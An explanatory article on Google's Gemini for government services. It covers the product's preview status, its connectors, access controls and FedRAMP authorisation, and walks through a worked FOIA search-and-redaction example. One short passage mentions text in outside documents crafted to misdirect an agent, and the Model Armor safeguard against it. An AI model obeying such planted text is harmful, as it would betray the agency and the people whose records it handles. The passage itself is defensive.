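# Gemini for government services: Google's AI agents for public agencies

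## The announcement and its background

Gemini for government services is Google software that searches and reads US public agencies' records, answers staff questions about them with citations, and carries out multi-step office tasks. Google announced it on 20 October 2026 at its Public Sector Summit in Washington, D.C., for federal, state and local agencies. It combines Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them, with written instructions for particular government tasks, links to the systems where agencies keep their files, and software from other companies. It is still a preview, released for testing before general sale.

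Google Public Sector, the part of the company that sells to governments and schools, announced Gemini for Government Services in a press release, *Google Public Sector Launches Gemini for Government Services* (Google Cloud, 2026). *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* (Will, 2026), a report for the trade news site FedScoop, listed the work Google had in mind: interpreting policy, supporting procurement and compliance, taking in documents, answering constituents and putting official text into plain language. Google named the US Department of Health and Human Services and the State of Missouri as early users. The release, as quoted by Will, said the product "will meet the highest security and compliance standards required", which is a commitment rather than evidence of certification.

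### The status of the preview

Google has described the release in two ways, according to a comparison of the company's own texts in Digital Matters' blog post *Gemini for Government Services* (27 October 2026). Karen Dahut, chief executive of Google Public Sector, wrote "private preview" in her recap of the summit. Thomas Kurian, chief executive of Google Cloud, wrote only that the product was in preview, as does the product page. A cloud software preview usually lacks the guarantees of a finished service, and a private preview is open only to customers the vendor admits. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only Kurian's post could easily assume that any agency could turn the product on.

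The narrower description seems to be correct. Digital Matters found no way for an agency to join except by contacting Google's sales staff, and EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026) described a test among chosen agencies. According to the same article, Chris Hein, field chief technology officer at Google Public Sector, told Nextgov/FCW, a federal technology news outlet, that Google was adding agencies to gather feedback and expected broader availability later in 2026. Nextgov/FCW reported that Google had set no target date.

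Public reporting shows no change by early December 2026, which left less than four weeks for Hein's expectation to come true. *Google Public Sector unveils GBP-style Gemini partner push* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in early November that Google had set aside $45 million for partner firms' work deploying Gemini in US government and education, along with training and incentives for partners that help with sales. That money supports Gemini in general and does not change the preview. As long as Google controls admission to the preview, only the agencies it admits can measure how well the product works on real records.

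### Three similar names

Google has given three of its offerings names that are easy to confuse.

| Name | Announced | What it is | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | 21 August 2025 | A broad package of Google's AI tools and cloud services | US federal agencies |
| Gemini agent | 8 October 2026 | A general assistant for office work | Workplaces of any kind |
| Gemini for government services | 20 October 2026 | The Gemini agent with additions for public agencies | Federal, state and local agencies |

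The August 2025 package came out of OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, negotiates software deals for the whole government. Under the agreement, federal agencies got the package for a token price (GSA, 2025). *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) lists a search tool for an organisation's own data, image and video generation, ready-made AI agents for research, and a way for employees to build their own agents. It also mentions connectors to agencies' data and a gallery of agents from Google and other suppliers.

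In December 2025, the package became available through GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI portal. According to Google Cloud, more than three million civilian and military personnel can use it there for unclassified work. The company later added Agent Designer, which lets those users build an agent by describing in ordinary language what it should do.

In 2026 Google began to sell versions of its AI for particular fields. Google Cloud (2026) launched one for financial services in August. The Gemini agent followed on 8 October, and Kurian (2026), in *Gemini at Work 2026*, presented it as "a single, universal agent for work" that answers questions, produces documents and images, and writes and runs code. The announcement included versions for financial services and legal teams. The government version came twelve days later. Like them, it is a general agent with instructions and connections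 for one line of work.

The October product is less new than the launch might suggest. Dahut's list for the 2025 package, fourteen months earlier, already included connectors, ready-made agents and agents from other suppliers. The newer parts are the underlying general agent and the written instructions for particular government tasks. The new product is also intended for state and local agencies from the start, whereas GSA negotiated the 2025 deal for federal agencies.

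Confusing the names can lead to mistakes, most likely about security approval. Dahut wrote in 2025 that Gemini for Government included features authorised at the High level of FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for federal use. Digital Matters found no published FedRAMP authorisation for Gemini for government services as of late October 2026. The new product may well run on cloud services that are already authorised, but a purchasing officer could not infer that from the older announcement.

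The three million people on GenAI.mil had access to the earlier package, not the new product, and that figure doesn't show how many used it. At the October summit, Dahut said that Gemini had "powered flight readiness and astronaut safety for Artemis II" and spoke of its part in America.gov, the administration's new website for public services, as Will reported. Those examples involve Gemini models in other settings, so they don't show how the new product handles an agency's files.

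### Agents and grounding

Gemini is built on a language model, a kind of AI that takes in text and produces more text. In a chatbot, the model replies to a user's question and then stops. An agent is the same kind of model inside a program that lets it operate other software. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search function for the agency's document store or a command that opens a file. The model writes a request to use one of the tools. The program runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a step that a person has to approve.

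If a resident asks a county for its correspondence with a paving contractor, an agent might search the mail archive for the company's name, find that staff mostly referred to the job by a project number, and search again for the number. A single search for the company's name would have missed the messages that used only the number. But if the agent never queries the older system that holds half the contract files, every later step will rely on incomplete records, however well the agent reads them.

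Grounding addresses a different weakness. A model on its own answers from patterns learned in training, which do not normally include an agency's case files and can produce a fluent statement with no source. With grounding, the software first retrieves passages from documents and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them and cites them. Staff can then check the answer against the cited page.

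A citation shows the reader where to look, but somebody still has to check that the page supports the sentence. Citations also can't reveal documents that the search missed, which matters more for some jobs than others. Someone with a question about travel rules may need only one regulation, so an answer that cites the right one is enough. Someone answering a records request has to look for every document that fits it, and an answer with five accurate citations might leave out fifty emails with no sign on the screen that they are missing. Researchers call the share of relevant documents that a search finds its recall, and in records work recall matters at least as much as the accuracy of any single answer.

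### How a records request runs

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, gives any person the right to ask a federal executive agency for its records. Requesters do not have to be US citizens or give a reason, but they must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The law does not cover Congress or the federal courts.

The agency's FOIA office starts by logging the request, working out which offices and systems probably hold the material, and asking the people there to search for it. Courts require a search reasonably calculated to find the relevant records, not a perfect one, and an agency defending itself has to explain where it looked and how. A search tool therefore has to record where and how it looked, so that an official can describe the search to a judge.

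Staff then review the records found. They discard material outside the request and check the rest for information the agency may withhold. They may have to consult another agency whose information appears in a file, or give a company the chance to object to the release of its commercial data. They then redact, or remove, the exempt passages. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate, and ordinarily must mark on the page where it removed something and under which exemption.

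Finally, the agency releases the records and explains what it withheld. The requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency and can then sue in federal court, where the agency must justify each withholding.

The law gives an agency 20 working days to decide on a request, though people often take this as the deadline for handing over the documents. In 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *CREW v. FEC* that within this time the agency must at least gather and review the documents and tell the requester what it intends to release and withhold, and why. It must then release the records promptly. An agency can take ten more working days in unusual circumstances, such as when the records are voluminous or held in field offices. If it misses the limit, the requester can go to court without first appealing to the agency. Most of the search and review has to happen before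 the decision, so the time limit covers the stages that take the most labour.

### Grounds for withholding

FOIA has nine exemptions. In brief, they cover:

1. properly classified information on national defence or foreign policy;
2. an agency's internal personnel rules and practices;
3. information that another federal statute protects from disclosure;
4. trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information;
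5. internal government communications that a legal privilege protects, such as legal advice and the discussion that comes before a decision;
6. personnel, medical and similar files whose release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy;
7. law-enforcement records whose release would cause one of several listed harms, such as exposing a confidential source;
8. reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions;
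9. geological information about wells.

Some of these exemptions require a reader to know much more than others. A Social Security number has a fixed form, so software has long been able to find one. The fifth exemption depends on questions such as whether an email records a debate before a decision or simply announces the decision. A word or phrase in the email is seldom enough to settle this, because the answer depends on who wrote the email, when, and what the agency did next.

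Since the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency may withhold information that fits an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The appeals court in Washington enforced this "foreseeable-harm rule" in 2021, in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI*. It rejected generic statements that release would chill candid discussion and required the agency to connect the harm to the particular information it was withholding. So even if an AI tool correctly labels a passage as internal deliberation, an official still has to decide whether releasing it would do any harm, and be able to say what that harm would be.

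State and local agencies follow their own state's public records law, often called a "sunshine" law, a term that in some states also covers open meetings rules. These laws vary widely. Missouri's Sunshine Law gives an agency three business days to act on a request, though it can explain a delay and say when the records will be ready. California allows ten days to decide whether an agency holds records it must disclose, and up to fourteen more in some cases. In Texas, an agency that wants to withhold information must usually ask the state attorney general for a ruling. The federal exemptions and the foreseeable-harm rule do not bind state or local agencies. An AI agent's instructions for handling FOIA requests would therefore be wrong for agencies in Missouri or Texas unless someone rewrote them for that state.

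### Requests and backlog

The number of federal FOIA requests has risen steeply. The Justice Department's Office of Information Policy, which compiles agencies' annual FOIA reports, counted about 930,000 requests in fiscal year 2022, about 1.2 million in 2023 and about 1.5 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Agencies closed almost as many requests as they received in 2024, but the backlog still grew by a third, from about 201,000 requests to about 267,000.

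The backlog counts only requests that have passed their legal deadline, so it can rise even when the total number of open requests holds steady. To reduce it, agencies have to close more requests than they receive, or at least get to the old ones sooner.

Handling Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests attracts software companies because agencies cannot control how many requests arrive, the law sets a deadline for each one, and much of the labour goes into finding files and reading them page by page. Google's examples at the launch involved these tasks. EconoTimes described agents that would find material relevant to a FOIA request and suggest passages for an employee to consider redacting.

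The national totals are only a rough guide to who would benefit. The Department of Homeland Security receives more than half of all federal requests, and a large share of those come from people, or their lawyers, who want their own immigration files. Staff usually know which file they need and spend most of their effort reading and redacting it. A journalist's request for two years of emails across several offices requires a much harder search and more judgement. A tool that sped up work on immigration files could therefore cut the federal backlog considerably while doing little for requests like the journalist's.

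## How Google says the service works

Whether Gemini for government services could help with both a journalist's request and an immigration file depends largely on which systems it can search and how thoroughly. Google has published little technical detail about the product, but it documents Gemini Enterprise, its general platform for workplace AI, at length. The product's page is in the Gemini Enterprise section of Google Cloud's website, so the government product probably works the same way. Security approvals apply to named services, so it is much less safe to assume that Gemini Enterprise's approvals cover the government product.

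### The five parts

According to Digital Matters, Kurian's launch post divided the product into skills, connectors, partner-built agents, a control plane and a network of partner firms. The press release, as Will quoted it, had a slightly different list that included the underlying Gemini platform and left out the control plane.

A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of task. Google's examples are procurement checks, cross-referencing regulations, and FOIA work including redaction. When the task comes up, the program adds the instructions to what the model reads, without retraining the model. A redaction skill could specify the exemptions, the order in which to check them, and the label to put beside each suggested deletion. Google says the skills come from "domain experts", who could work for Google, a partner or the agency.

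Connectors link the agent to the systems where an agency keeps its cases, accounts, personnel files and documents. Google named Salesforce, ServiceNow, Oracle, SharePoint and its own Google Workspace.

Partner agents are ready-made agents from other software companies. Google named only one of these companies, SZNS Solutions, and promised that a person would approve each consequential step the agents take. That is little detail for software that another company designed and that would act on an agency's records.

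The control plane gives security staff one place to set policy for every agent and keep audit logs. *Gemini for Government* (Moon, 2026) described similar tools for the earlier package: a dashboard for monitoring an agency's AI systems, and an Agent Registry that shows administrators which agents are active and which data sources each one uses. Any large agency would need such tools, because when employees can build their own agents in ordinary language, as they can on GenAI.mil, the number of agents with access to personnel files could grow without the security office noticing.

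Firms in the partner network install and adapt the software. Google named 13, including Accenture Federal Services, Deloitte and the defence contractor SAIC. Lagonsin reported that the partner funding Google announced in November came with support for software vendors and a partner-led programme to help users get started. Google evidently expects many agencies to need outside help, much of which is likely to involve setting up the connectors.

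### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector has to sign in to another system, search it and turn the results into something the agent can use. Google Cloud's *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store* describes how to connect Gemini Enterprise to SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices store and share documents. An administrator must register Gemini Enterprise with the organisation's Microsoft sign-in system and obtain credentials for it. A SharePoint administrator must also consent to the permissions that Gemini Enterprise needs. The setup has options for Microsoft's separate clouds for US government customers.

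The administrator can limit a live connection to particular sites and folders, or exclude some. A request for anything outside those limits either fails or returns no results. This can mislead someone searching for records, because an empty result could mean that the agency has no such documents or that someone excluded the folder. A FOIA officer would need to see the filter settings to know which.

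Some connectors can also change content. According to Google Cloud, the SharePoint connector can upload documents, create pages, and rename or move files. The administrator chooses which of these actions to enable. Agents that only search records don't need these actions, and an agency legally required to preserve its files has good reason to leave them off for such agents.

If a system has no ready-made connector, an agency can build one with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer sets up a program called an MCP server that connects to the system. The server lists the operations it offers, such as looking up a permit by address, and the inputs each one needs. The agent chooses an operation and sends the inputs, and the server runs the operation in the system and returns the result. The agent needs no code specific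 to that system, and another company's agent could use the same server.

That makes MCP the most likely route to old or unusual databases, which often hold the records that requesters want. Agencies can also buy MCP servers. *Gemini Enterprise*, a product documentation page from the software company CData, explains how to connect CData's service to Google's platform so that staff can ask plain-language questions about live data. An agency that did this would have another company's service between its records and the agent, and would need to check that service's security too.

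### One query from start to finish

Suppose a FOIA officer asks for documents about a bridge inspection contract. The agency has a live connection to SharePoint and has copied an older archive into Google's search index.

The officer first signs in through the agency's identity provider, the system that confirms who a user is. Google uses it to determine which documents the officer may see, according to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*. The agent then turns the request into one or more searches.

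For SharePoint, Gemini Enterprise sends the text of the query directly to Microsoft, under an authorisation the officer has given, and Microsoft's search engine finds the matches. For the archive, Gemini Enterprise searches the copy and checks the permissions it copied with the documents. It then blends the two sets of results.

The model then writes its cited answer from the passages that the two searches returned. For SharePoint, Gemini can use only what Microsoft's search engine returns, and Google does not control that engine. A better model could find more by trying more search terms.

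Finally, the system logs the activity. *Commonly-asked questions on Gemini security and compliance*, from the Google reseller Digicloud Africa, describes Google Cloud's audit logs as immutable, meaning that nobody can edit them afterwards. A log that shows only who used the system and when would satisfy a security team, but an official who has to explain a search to a judge would also need the search terms, the systems searched, the filters in force and any connection that failed. Agencies in the preview should check that they can get all of these from the log.

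### What "data in place" means

According to Digital Matters, Google says the product reads data where it is already stored, so agencies don't have to move their records into Google. This is true of only some connections.

Google's connectors work in two ways. A federated connector queries the source each time someone searches and adds nothing to Google's index. An ingestion connector copies the documents into Google Cloud and indexes them, and later searches use the copy. The SharePoint connector offers both, so an administrator chooses during setup whether to copy the documents into Google Cloud.

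Google Cloud acknowledges in its introduction to connectors that live search, which leaves records where they are, may give lower-quality results because the platform has not indexed the data. Copying the data can improve the results, according to the same page, but takes more storage and time. *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, also lists slower results as a drawback of live search. Live search may therefore be the worse option for records requests, which depend heavily on finding all the relevant records.

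Copies go out of date between syncs. By default, an incremental sync runs every three hours and picks up new and changed documents, but not deletions or changes in users' permissions. Only a full sync picks up deletions, and an agency can schedule one anywhere from every three hours to once a week. An agency that had lawfully destroyed a file could therefore still have a searchable copy of it for days. SharePoint customers can turn on real-time updates for documents, but these don't include changes to users and groups.

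Large collections make this harder. In Google's planning figures, a connection that makes 20 queries a second processes about 1.7 million records a day. At that rate, a full sync of ten million records would take almost six days, so it couldn't run daily.

Even with a live connection, some information leaves the source system:

- The text of the query goes to the company that runs the source. Google warns that this company may associate the query with the user's identity, and that with several live sources connected, the query may go to all of them. An investigator who typed an employee's name could be sending that name to every connected system.
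- The passages that match go to Google's computers, because the model runs there and can't answer from text it hasn't received.
- The answer may quote or summarise those passages, and it appears in Gemini, outside the system that held the original.

A cache keeps data that the system has recently processed so that it can respond faster next time. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists in-memory caching as an authorised feature for federal use but tells agencies to turn off durable caching. With a live connection and durable caching off, "data in place" fairly describes where an agency's files are stored, but not where Google processes them.

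### Who can see what

Agencies usually control access in two ways. Role-based permissions depend on a person's job, so every grants officer can open the grants system, for example. Record-level permissions apply to individual documents, so perhaps only two of those officers can open the file on a disputed award. An AI search tool has to respect both, or a summary could reveal the contents of a file the user can't open.

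With a live SharePoint connection, the search uses the officer's own authorisation, and Microsoft's current permissions should apply. With a copied source, Gemini Enterprise works from a copy of the permissions. It records which groups each user belongs to and which pages each group may read, and uses both to decide what each user can see. If an employee leaves the personnel office on Monday, the copy may still list them in the personnel group until the next identity sync. Agencies can schedule these syncs every 30 minutes, or as rarely as every seven days.

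Google's documentation contains several limits that could surprise a large agency. Google Cloud allows 3,000 readers per document, counting each group or individually listed person as one reader. An agency that assigns access through groups is unlikely to reach that number, but one that lists people individually might. Administrators must turn on access control when they create a data store and cannot add it later. If they change the identity provider, they must delete and recreate existing data stores for the new settings to apply.

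Databases may need more care than documents. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, Gemini fetched data from BigQuery, Google's system for storing and analysing large tables, through the application's own account, so a test user's narrower permissions had no effect. The reply added that Gemini does not automatically apply BigQuery's limits on particular rows and columns, and that an administrator has to build them into the data source. A forum reply is weaker evidence than Google's documentation, and Google may have changed the behaviour since. But an agency could test this in an afternoon with one restricted table and one account that should not be able to read it.

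Settings of this kind do not correct permissions that were already wrong. Many offices have files that every employee could open but nobody would have come across, and a good search tool finds them.

### Encryption, location and boundaries

Google offers several further controls, and each protects against something different.

Customer-managed encryption keys let the agency control the keys that encrypt its stored data, including who may use them and how often they change. If the agency disables a key, the data encrypted with it becomes unreadable. The encryption protects copied documents and other stored material, but the model still needs unencrypted text to answer questions about it.

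VPC Service Controls draw a boundary around an agency's cloud services. They block access from untrusted places outside it and make it harder for someone with a stolen password to copy data out to another account. Under Google's data residency commitment, federal customers choose a location called "US multi-region", which keeps data in US data centres.

Assured Workloads is a Google Cloud service that creates a folder with restrictions for a particular security standard. A federal agency must put all its Gemini for Government resources inside one of these folders. The FedRAMP High Data Boundary is the set of restrictions for the strictest FedRAMP level. An administrator creates the folder, sets up a project in it, configures the network, creates the Gemini application in the US location and connects the data. The folder enforces some choices automatically, including the location.

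Several of these protections do not apply when an agency turns on grounding with Google Search, a common feature that lets the model draw on public web results. Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls* lists data residency, customer-managed keys, VPC Service Controls and Access Transparency, which is Google's log of its own staff's access to customer data. An employee with permission to change the setting could weaken all four controls by turning it on to get fresher answers. Google tells federal agencies at the High level to turn Search grounding off and lists another feature, Web Grounding for Enterprise, as authorised.

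Documents from outside an agency can also contain text meant to misdirect an agent. Google's stated safeguard is Model Armor, which Moon said protects against such text, leaks of sensitive data and harmful content. Google tells Defense Department customers working at Impact Level 4, a standard for sensitive but unclassified information, to turn Model Armor off because the department has not finished reviewing it.

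Customers still have to do much of the work themselves. Google Cloud offers a tool that automates the basic setup of a secure environment, but the company says agencies must still enforce their own specific guardrails for sensitive AI work. A federal department has specialist staff for this, but a small county may have to rely on a partner firm or go without.

### What has authorisation

Although the new product has no published FedRAMP authorisation of its own, the environment beneath it is in better shape. Google's September guidance lists the status of each component of the older package, Gemini for Government:

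| Component | FedRAMP High | Defense Department Impact Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise and the service that runs the models | Authorised | Authorised |
| Cloud Storage and BigQuery | Authorised | Authorised |
| Skills | Authorised | Under review |
| Live connectors to Google Workspace and outside systems | Authorised | Under review |
| Agent Designer and Agent Gallery | Authorised | Under review |
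| Model Armor | Authorised | Under review |

The July version of Google Cloud's guidance did not list skills or live connectors among the authorised features. Google added them between late July and late September, less than three months before it launched a product that consists largely of skills and connectors. An agency could therefore quite plausibly run most of the new product within components that already have High authorisation. A security officer would still want Google to confirm this in writing, since the guidance covers the older package and predates the new one.

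Google includes connectors to outside systems in the authorisation only once they are generally available or in public preview, so a connector in private preview would fall outside it. Google's table covers live connectors to outside systems, such as Salesforce and Microsoft's government clouds, but does not list connectors that copy data from those systems. An agency that followed the table would therefore have to use live search for SharePoint, which Google warns has lower search quality. The table also leaves out connectors that an agency builds through MCP. It includes the Agent Gallery, but approval of the gallery does not necessarily cover every partner's agent in it.

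The setup instructions in the same document appear to contradict its table. They still name Cloud Storage and BigQuery as the authorised data stores and don't mention SharePoint or Salesforce. Google may have updated the table but not the instructions. An agency that followed the instructions literally would connect only data already in Google Cloud, and would have to move other records there instead of leaving them in place.

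Some unauthorised features remain available inside the restricted folder, and agencies must deal with them one by one. Google gives instructions for turning off durable caching and the assistant's personalisation and memory. Kurian promoted memory as one of the things the Gemini agent carries between Workspace applications, so a federal agency's agent may retain less than the one in the announcement. A few unauthorised features cannot be turned off, such as connections to two other Google databases, Cloud SQL and Firestore. Google tells agencies to train staff not to use them.

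The older package also holds an approval under its own name, but at a much lower level. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists Gemini for Government as certified since 21 January 2026 in "Class B (Low)" under FedRAMP 20x, a newer route to approval. Google Cloud says this certification covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, and directs agencies with more sensitive data to the High guidance. Under the Low certification, an agency could use the package for published regulations, but not for the unredacted personnel files that a FOIA office ordinarily handles. Gemini's FedRAMP approvals therefore differ in both their level and the components they cover.

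FedRAMP is a federal programme, so state and local agencies may have to meet other rules, such as the FBI's security policy for criminal justice information, which police departments must follow. Google's guidance includes a column for that policy in its table of models, but Google addresses the guidance to federal agencies and the Defense Department.

### Models and training on agency data

The same table best indicates which models the new product could run. Google's entries include Gemini 4 Argon, several versions of the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash, and Anthropic's Claude models, which Google Cloud hosts. Google limits the built-in models for these deployments to generally available ones that can run in the US and meet its data residency commitments. Some models run only through a global service without those commitments, and Google leaves it to the agency to block them.

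Users can choose between models, and Google lists that choice as an authorised feature. This complicates testing, because two employees could ask the same question about the same records and get different answers if one selected Argon and the other a Flash model. An agency that measures accuracy in the preview should record which model it used, and test again when Google replaces that model.

Moon cited a "Data Privacy Guarantee" under which Google does not train its foundational models on customer data. Google Cloud's general service terms also bar Google from using customer data to train AI models unless the customer has given prior permission or instruction. An agency should therefore find out who can give that permission on its behalf, and whether any optional programme or setting counts as giving it.

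The promise is contractual, and an agency has no practical way to check it by inspecting Google's training data. The promise covers only training, so Google's computers can still process confidential passages without breaking it.

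## What it does with a records request, a compliance check and a policy question

Google advertises the product mainly for answering records requests, checking documents against rules and researching policy. Each task involves many smaller questions, some of which are far better suited to software than others.

Some of these questions have a checkable answer. Anyone can see whether an application form is signed by looking at its last page, so an official can confirm the software's answer and the agency can count how often it is wrong. Other questions need legal judgement, such as whether releasing an email would make officials less willing to discuss their options frankly. Two experienced FOIA lawyers could read the same email and disagree. To confirm the software's answer, an official has to work through the reasoning again, and there may be no agreed answer to compare it with.

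Google wants to cut manual work but leave consequential decisions to agency employees, according to EconoTimes. How much employees control then depends on which decisions count as consequential. Releasing a file obviously counts, but dropping a document from the search results because it looks irrelevant might not, even though the requester would never see that document.

### The two records agents

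Google's launch video showed two ready-made agents for records requests. GadgetBond's *Google introduces Gemini for government services in preview* (2026) includes a frame from the video in which they are labelled "FOIA & Public Records Discovery" and "FOIA Document Redaction". SZNS Solutions presumably made both, since it is the only agent maker that Google named.

For a records request, the discovery agent searches SharePoint, Google Drive and email archives, and gathers what it finds into a review set for staff to go through. The redaction agent then proposes passages to remove, links each one to an exemption, and produces a log of the exemptions used and a copy of the records for release.

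SZNS Solutions' *Capability Statement Q2 2025* (2025) describes an earlier project for GA Telesis, an aviation company that had to process thousands of documents a day under strict federal rules. SZNS automated much of that work with Document AI, Google Cloud's service for extracting text and data from documents. That experience is relevant to reading forms and scans in bulk, but less relevant to deciding whether a legal privilege covers an email.

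The *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* from HHS, one of the product's two named early users, describes a FOIA system that divides the work in much the same way ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). Software finds duplicates, helps staff decide which records fall within the request, and proposes redactions with a reason for each. Analysts approve the suggestions and make the "nuanced judgement calls" in a second review. HHS added direct searching of its record systems last, which is unsurprising given how much setup connectors need. The overview doesn't name the supplier, so it isn't evidence about Google's product.

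### An invented request, from arrival to review set

The request, people and emails in this example are invented. On Monday 2 November 2026, a reporter asks a federal land agency for "all records about the closure of Alder Creek campground this summer". The agency has until 2 December to decide, allowing for two federal holidays.

The software first turns the request into a search plan with a subject, dates and places to look. It might reasonably read "this summer" as June to August. But the agency closed part of the campground on 20 May, so the search would miss the decision and everything that led up to it. A FOIA officer has to decide what the reporter meant, and can phone to ask. The law lets the agency pause its response deadline once while it waits for the answer.

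The discovery agent then searches the connected systems. It can try more search terms than a busy employee would, but it will not find every record. A ranger's text messages may be only on the ranger's phone, and a photograph of a handwritten water-test sheet may contain no searchable text. The officer decides whom to ask for these records and whether the search has been thorough enough.

Suppose the agent finds 900 items. It removes duplicates, groups emails into threads, sets aside material that seems to be about something else, and leaves 340 documents for review. Each of these steps can lose a record:

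- Two copies of a memo may be identical except for a handwritten note in the margin of one. If the software compares only the typed text, it may discard the copy with the note.
- The last email in a thread usually repeats the earlier ones, so software can save reading time by keeping only that one. This loses any side conversation that branched off halfway through.
- A message with the subject line "Friday" may contain the only discussion of the closure's cost.

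Comparing two files shows whether they are identical, but deciding whether a document falls within the request can take judgement, especially when the request is vague. The officer could read a sample of the 560 discarded items to see whether any should have been kept.

In 2016, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *American Immigration Lawyers Association v. EOIR* that once an agency has identified a record as responsive, it can't black out parts merely because they concern another subject. It needs an exemption for each deletion. A skill with instructions to remove irrelevant paragraphs would therefore cause the agent to make unlawful redactions, possibly in every file.

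### One email thread

One of the 340 documents is an email that Dana Ruiz, a ranger, sent to the district manager on 14 May, six days before the closure. Three of its sentences need different treatment.

| Passage | What the text shows | What else an official needs to know | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr Hale at 41 Mill Road rang about the smell again." | A person's name and a street address | Whether he is a private citizen and the address is his home | Withhold the name and address, release the rest |
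| "The 12 May sample had four times the permitted level of E. coli." | A test result | Whether it can be separated from the discussion around it | Release |
| "I'd close the lower loop until August." | A recommendation | Who made the decision, when and on what grounds, and what harm release would do | Depends on the answers |

The address is the easiest to classify because it has a recognisable form and the legal test usually gives the same result. Officials weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in learning how the government does its work, and a home address seldom reveals anything about that. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to federal employees' home addresses in *Department of Defense v. FLRA* (1994) and allowed agencies to withhold them. The agent could still make a mistake, such as redacting the campground's own address from Ruiz's signature, but an officer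 who knows the campground would spot that immediately.

Ruiz's one-sentence recommendation is much harder to judge. She wrote it on 14 May, before the manager's decision on 20 May, so the privilege for internal deliberation seems to cover it. But in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a memo can lose this protection if the agency expressly adopts it in a final decision. If the manager announced the decision in an email that read, "I'm closing the lower loop for the reasons Dana gave on the 14th," the agency would probably have to release the recommendation.

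An agent would get this wrong if it classified each email separately. It might get it right by reading the whole thread, but only if the discovery agent had found the manager's email. If that email was in an excluded folder, the discovery agent would miss it, the redaction agent would wrongly propose a withholding, and the officer reviewing the proposal would have no reason to object.

Even if the manager never mentioned Ruiz's reasons, the officer would still have to apply the foreseeable-harm rule. By November the campground has reopened, and the officer must judge whether rangers would stop giving frank advice because the public learned that one of them had favoured closing some pitches until August. A cautious officer might think so and withhold the sentence, while another might release it. The agent could draft an argument for either choice.

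The agent could wrongly withhold the test result. The duty to release separable material extends to facts in a deliberative document, as the Supreme Court recognised in *EPA v. Mink* (1973). The bacteria count comes immediately before Ruiz's recommendation, so if the agent marks whole paragraphs, it will withhold both. The reporter would see a black box labelled as internal deliberation and have no way of knowing that it covered a laboratory result.

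Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warned that AI could lead agencies to withhold even more information. The agent's instructions could contribute to this. An agency that accidentally releases Mr Hale's address will probably hear about it, but nobody outside may ever discover that it withheld a sentence it could have released. Whoever writes a redaction skill therefore has good reason to tell the agent to flag anything doubtful. A busy reviewer may then accept the flags, since only removing one requires a decision. Asking the agent to mark single sentences and state the expected harm beside each one would at least show the reviewer what needs deciding.

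### The log and the release copy

Once the officer has accepted, changed or rejected the suggestions, the software can produce the exemption log and the release copy. Much of this work is clerical and checkable. Each redaction needs a label and a matching line in the log, and a program can quickly check every label against the log.

If the reporter sues, the agency will usually have to give the court a more detailed document than the log, called a Vaughn index after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*, which describes and justifies each withholding. A language model can easily write a fluent paragraph about protecting candid discussion for every line, but those paragraphs could be the kind of generic statement that the appeals court rejected in 2021. The officer has to check that each reason in the log fits the passage, and a reason that doesn't fit may be harder to notice in a polished draft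 than a blank space would be.

Withheld text has to be removed from the release copy, because text that is only covered up can be recovered. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black boxes over passages that reporters could still copy and paste into another program. Withheld text can also remain in a spreadsheet's hidden columns or in old comments in a Word file. If Mr Hale's address appears in eleven emails and the agent removes it from only ten, the agency has still disclosed it. A final search of the release copy for every withheld name and address would catch many of these mistakes, and software does that sort of search well.

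The officer then approves the release and sends it to the reporter. The software's share of the work might take an afternoon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request in fiscal year 2025, when the national backlog also reached a record. A request probably spends many of those days waiting for someone to start on it, so faster searching and redaction would help the reporter mainly by shortening the queue.

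### Bids, invoices and application papers

In a compliance check, the agent extracts the requirements from the rules, then looks for evidence of each one in the papers under review. It reports which requirements the papers seem to meet, citing both the rules and the papers. Google's examples include checks of bids, grant invoices and applications, and each involves both kinds of question.

| Check | Questions with a checkable answer | Questions that need judgement |
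|---|---|---|
| A bid against a request for proposals | Did it arrive on time? Is it within the page limit? Is the insurance certificate there? | Can the agency overlook a missing item? Is the bidder's past work similar enough? |
| A grant invoice against the award | Do the dates fall within the grant period? Does the total add up? | Was the cost reasonable? Did it benefit this project? |
| Application papers against each other | Is there a signature? Do the birth dates match? | Is a difference between two papers innocent? |

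A request for proposals sets out what an agency wants to buy and how it will choose a supplier. Its requirements may be spread over the main text, several attachments and later amendments. Suppose an amendment raised the page limit from 40 to 50. An agent that read only the original would report a 45-page bid as too long. A reviewer would see an accurate page count and a genuine citation, and would notice the error only if they knew about the amendment.

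A missing signature is easy to find, and the agent can report it, but a contracting officer has to decide whether the bid stays in the competition. That can be a legal question. Under the traditional federal rules for sealed bids, an agency could accept an unsigned bid if other signed material showed that the bidder meant to be bound by it.

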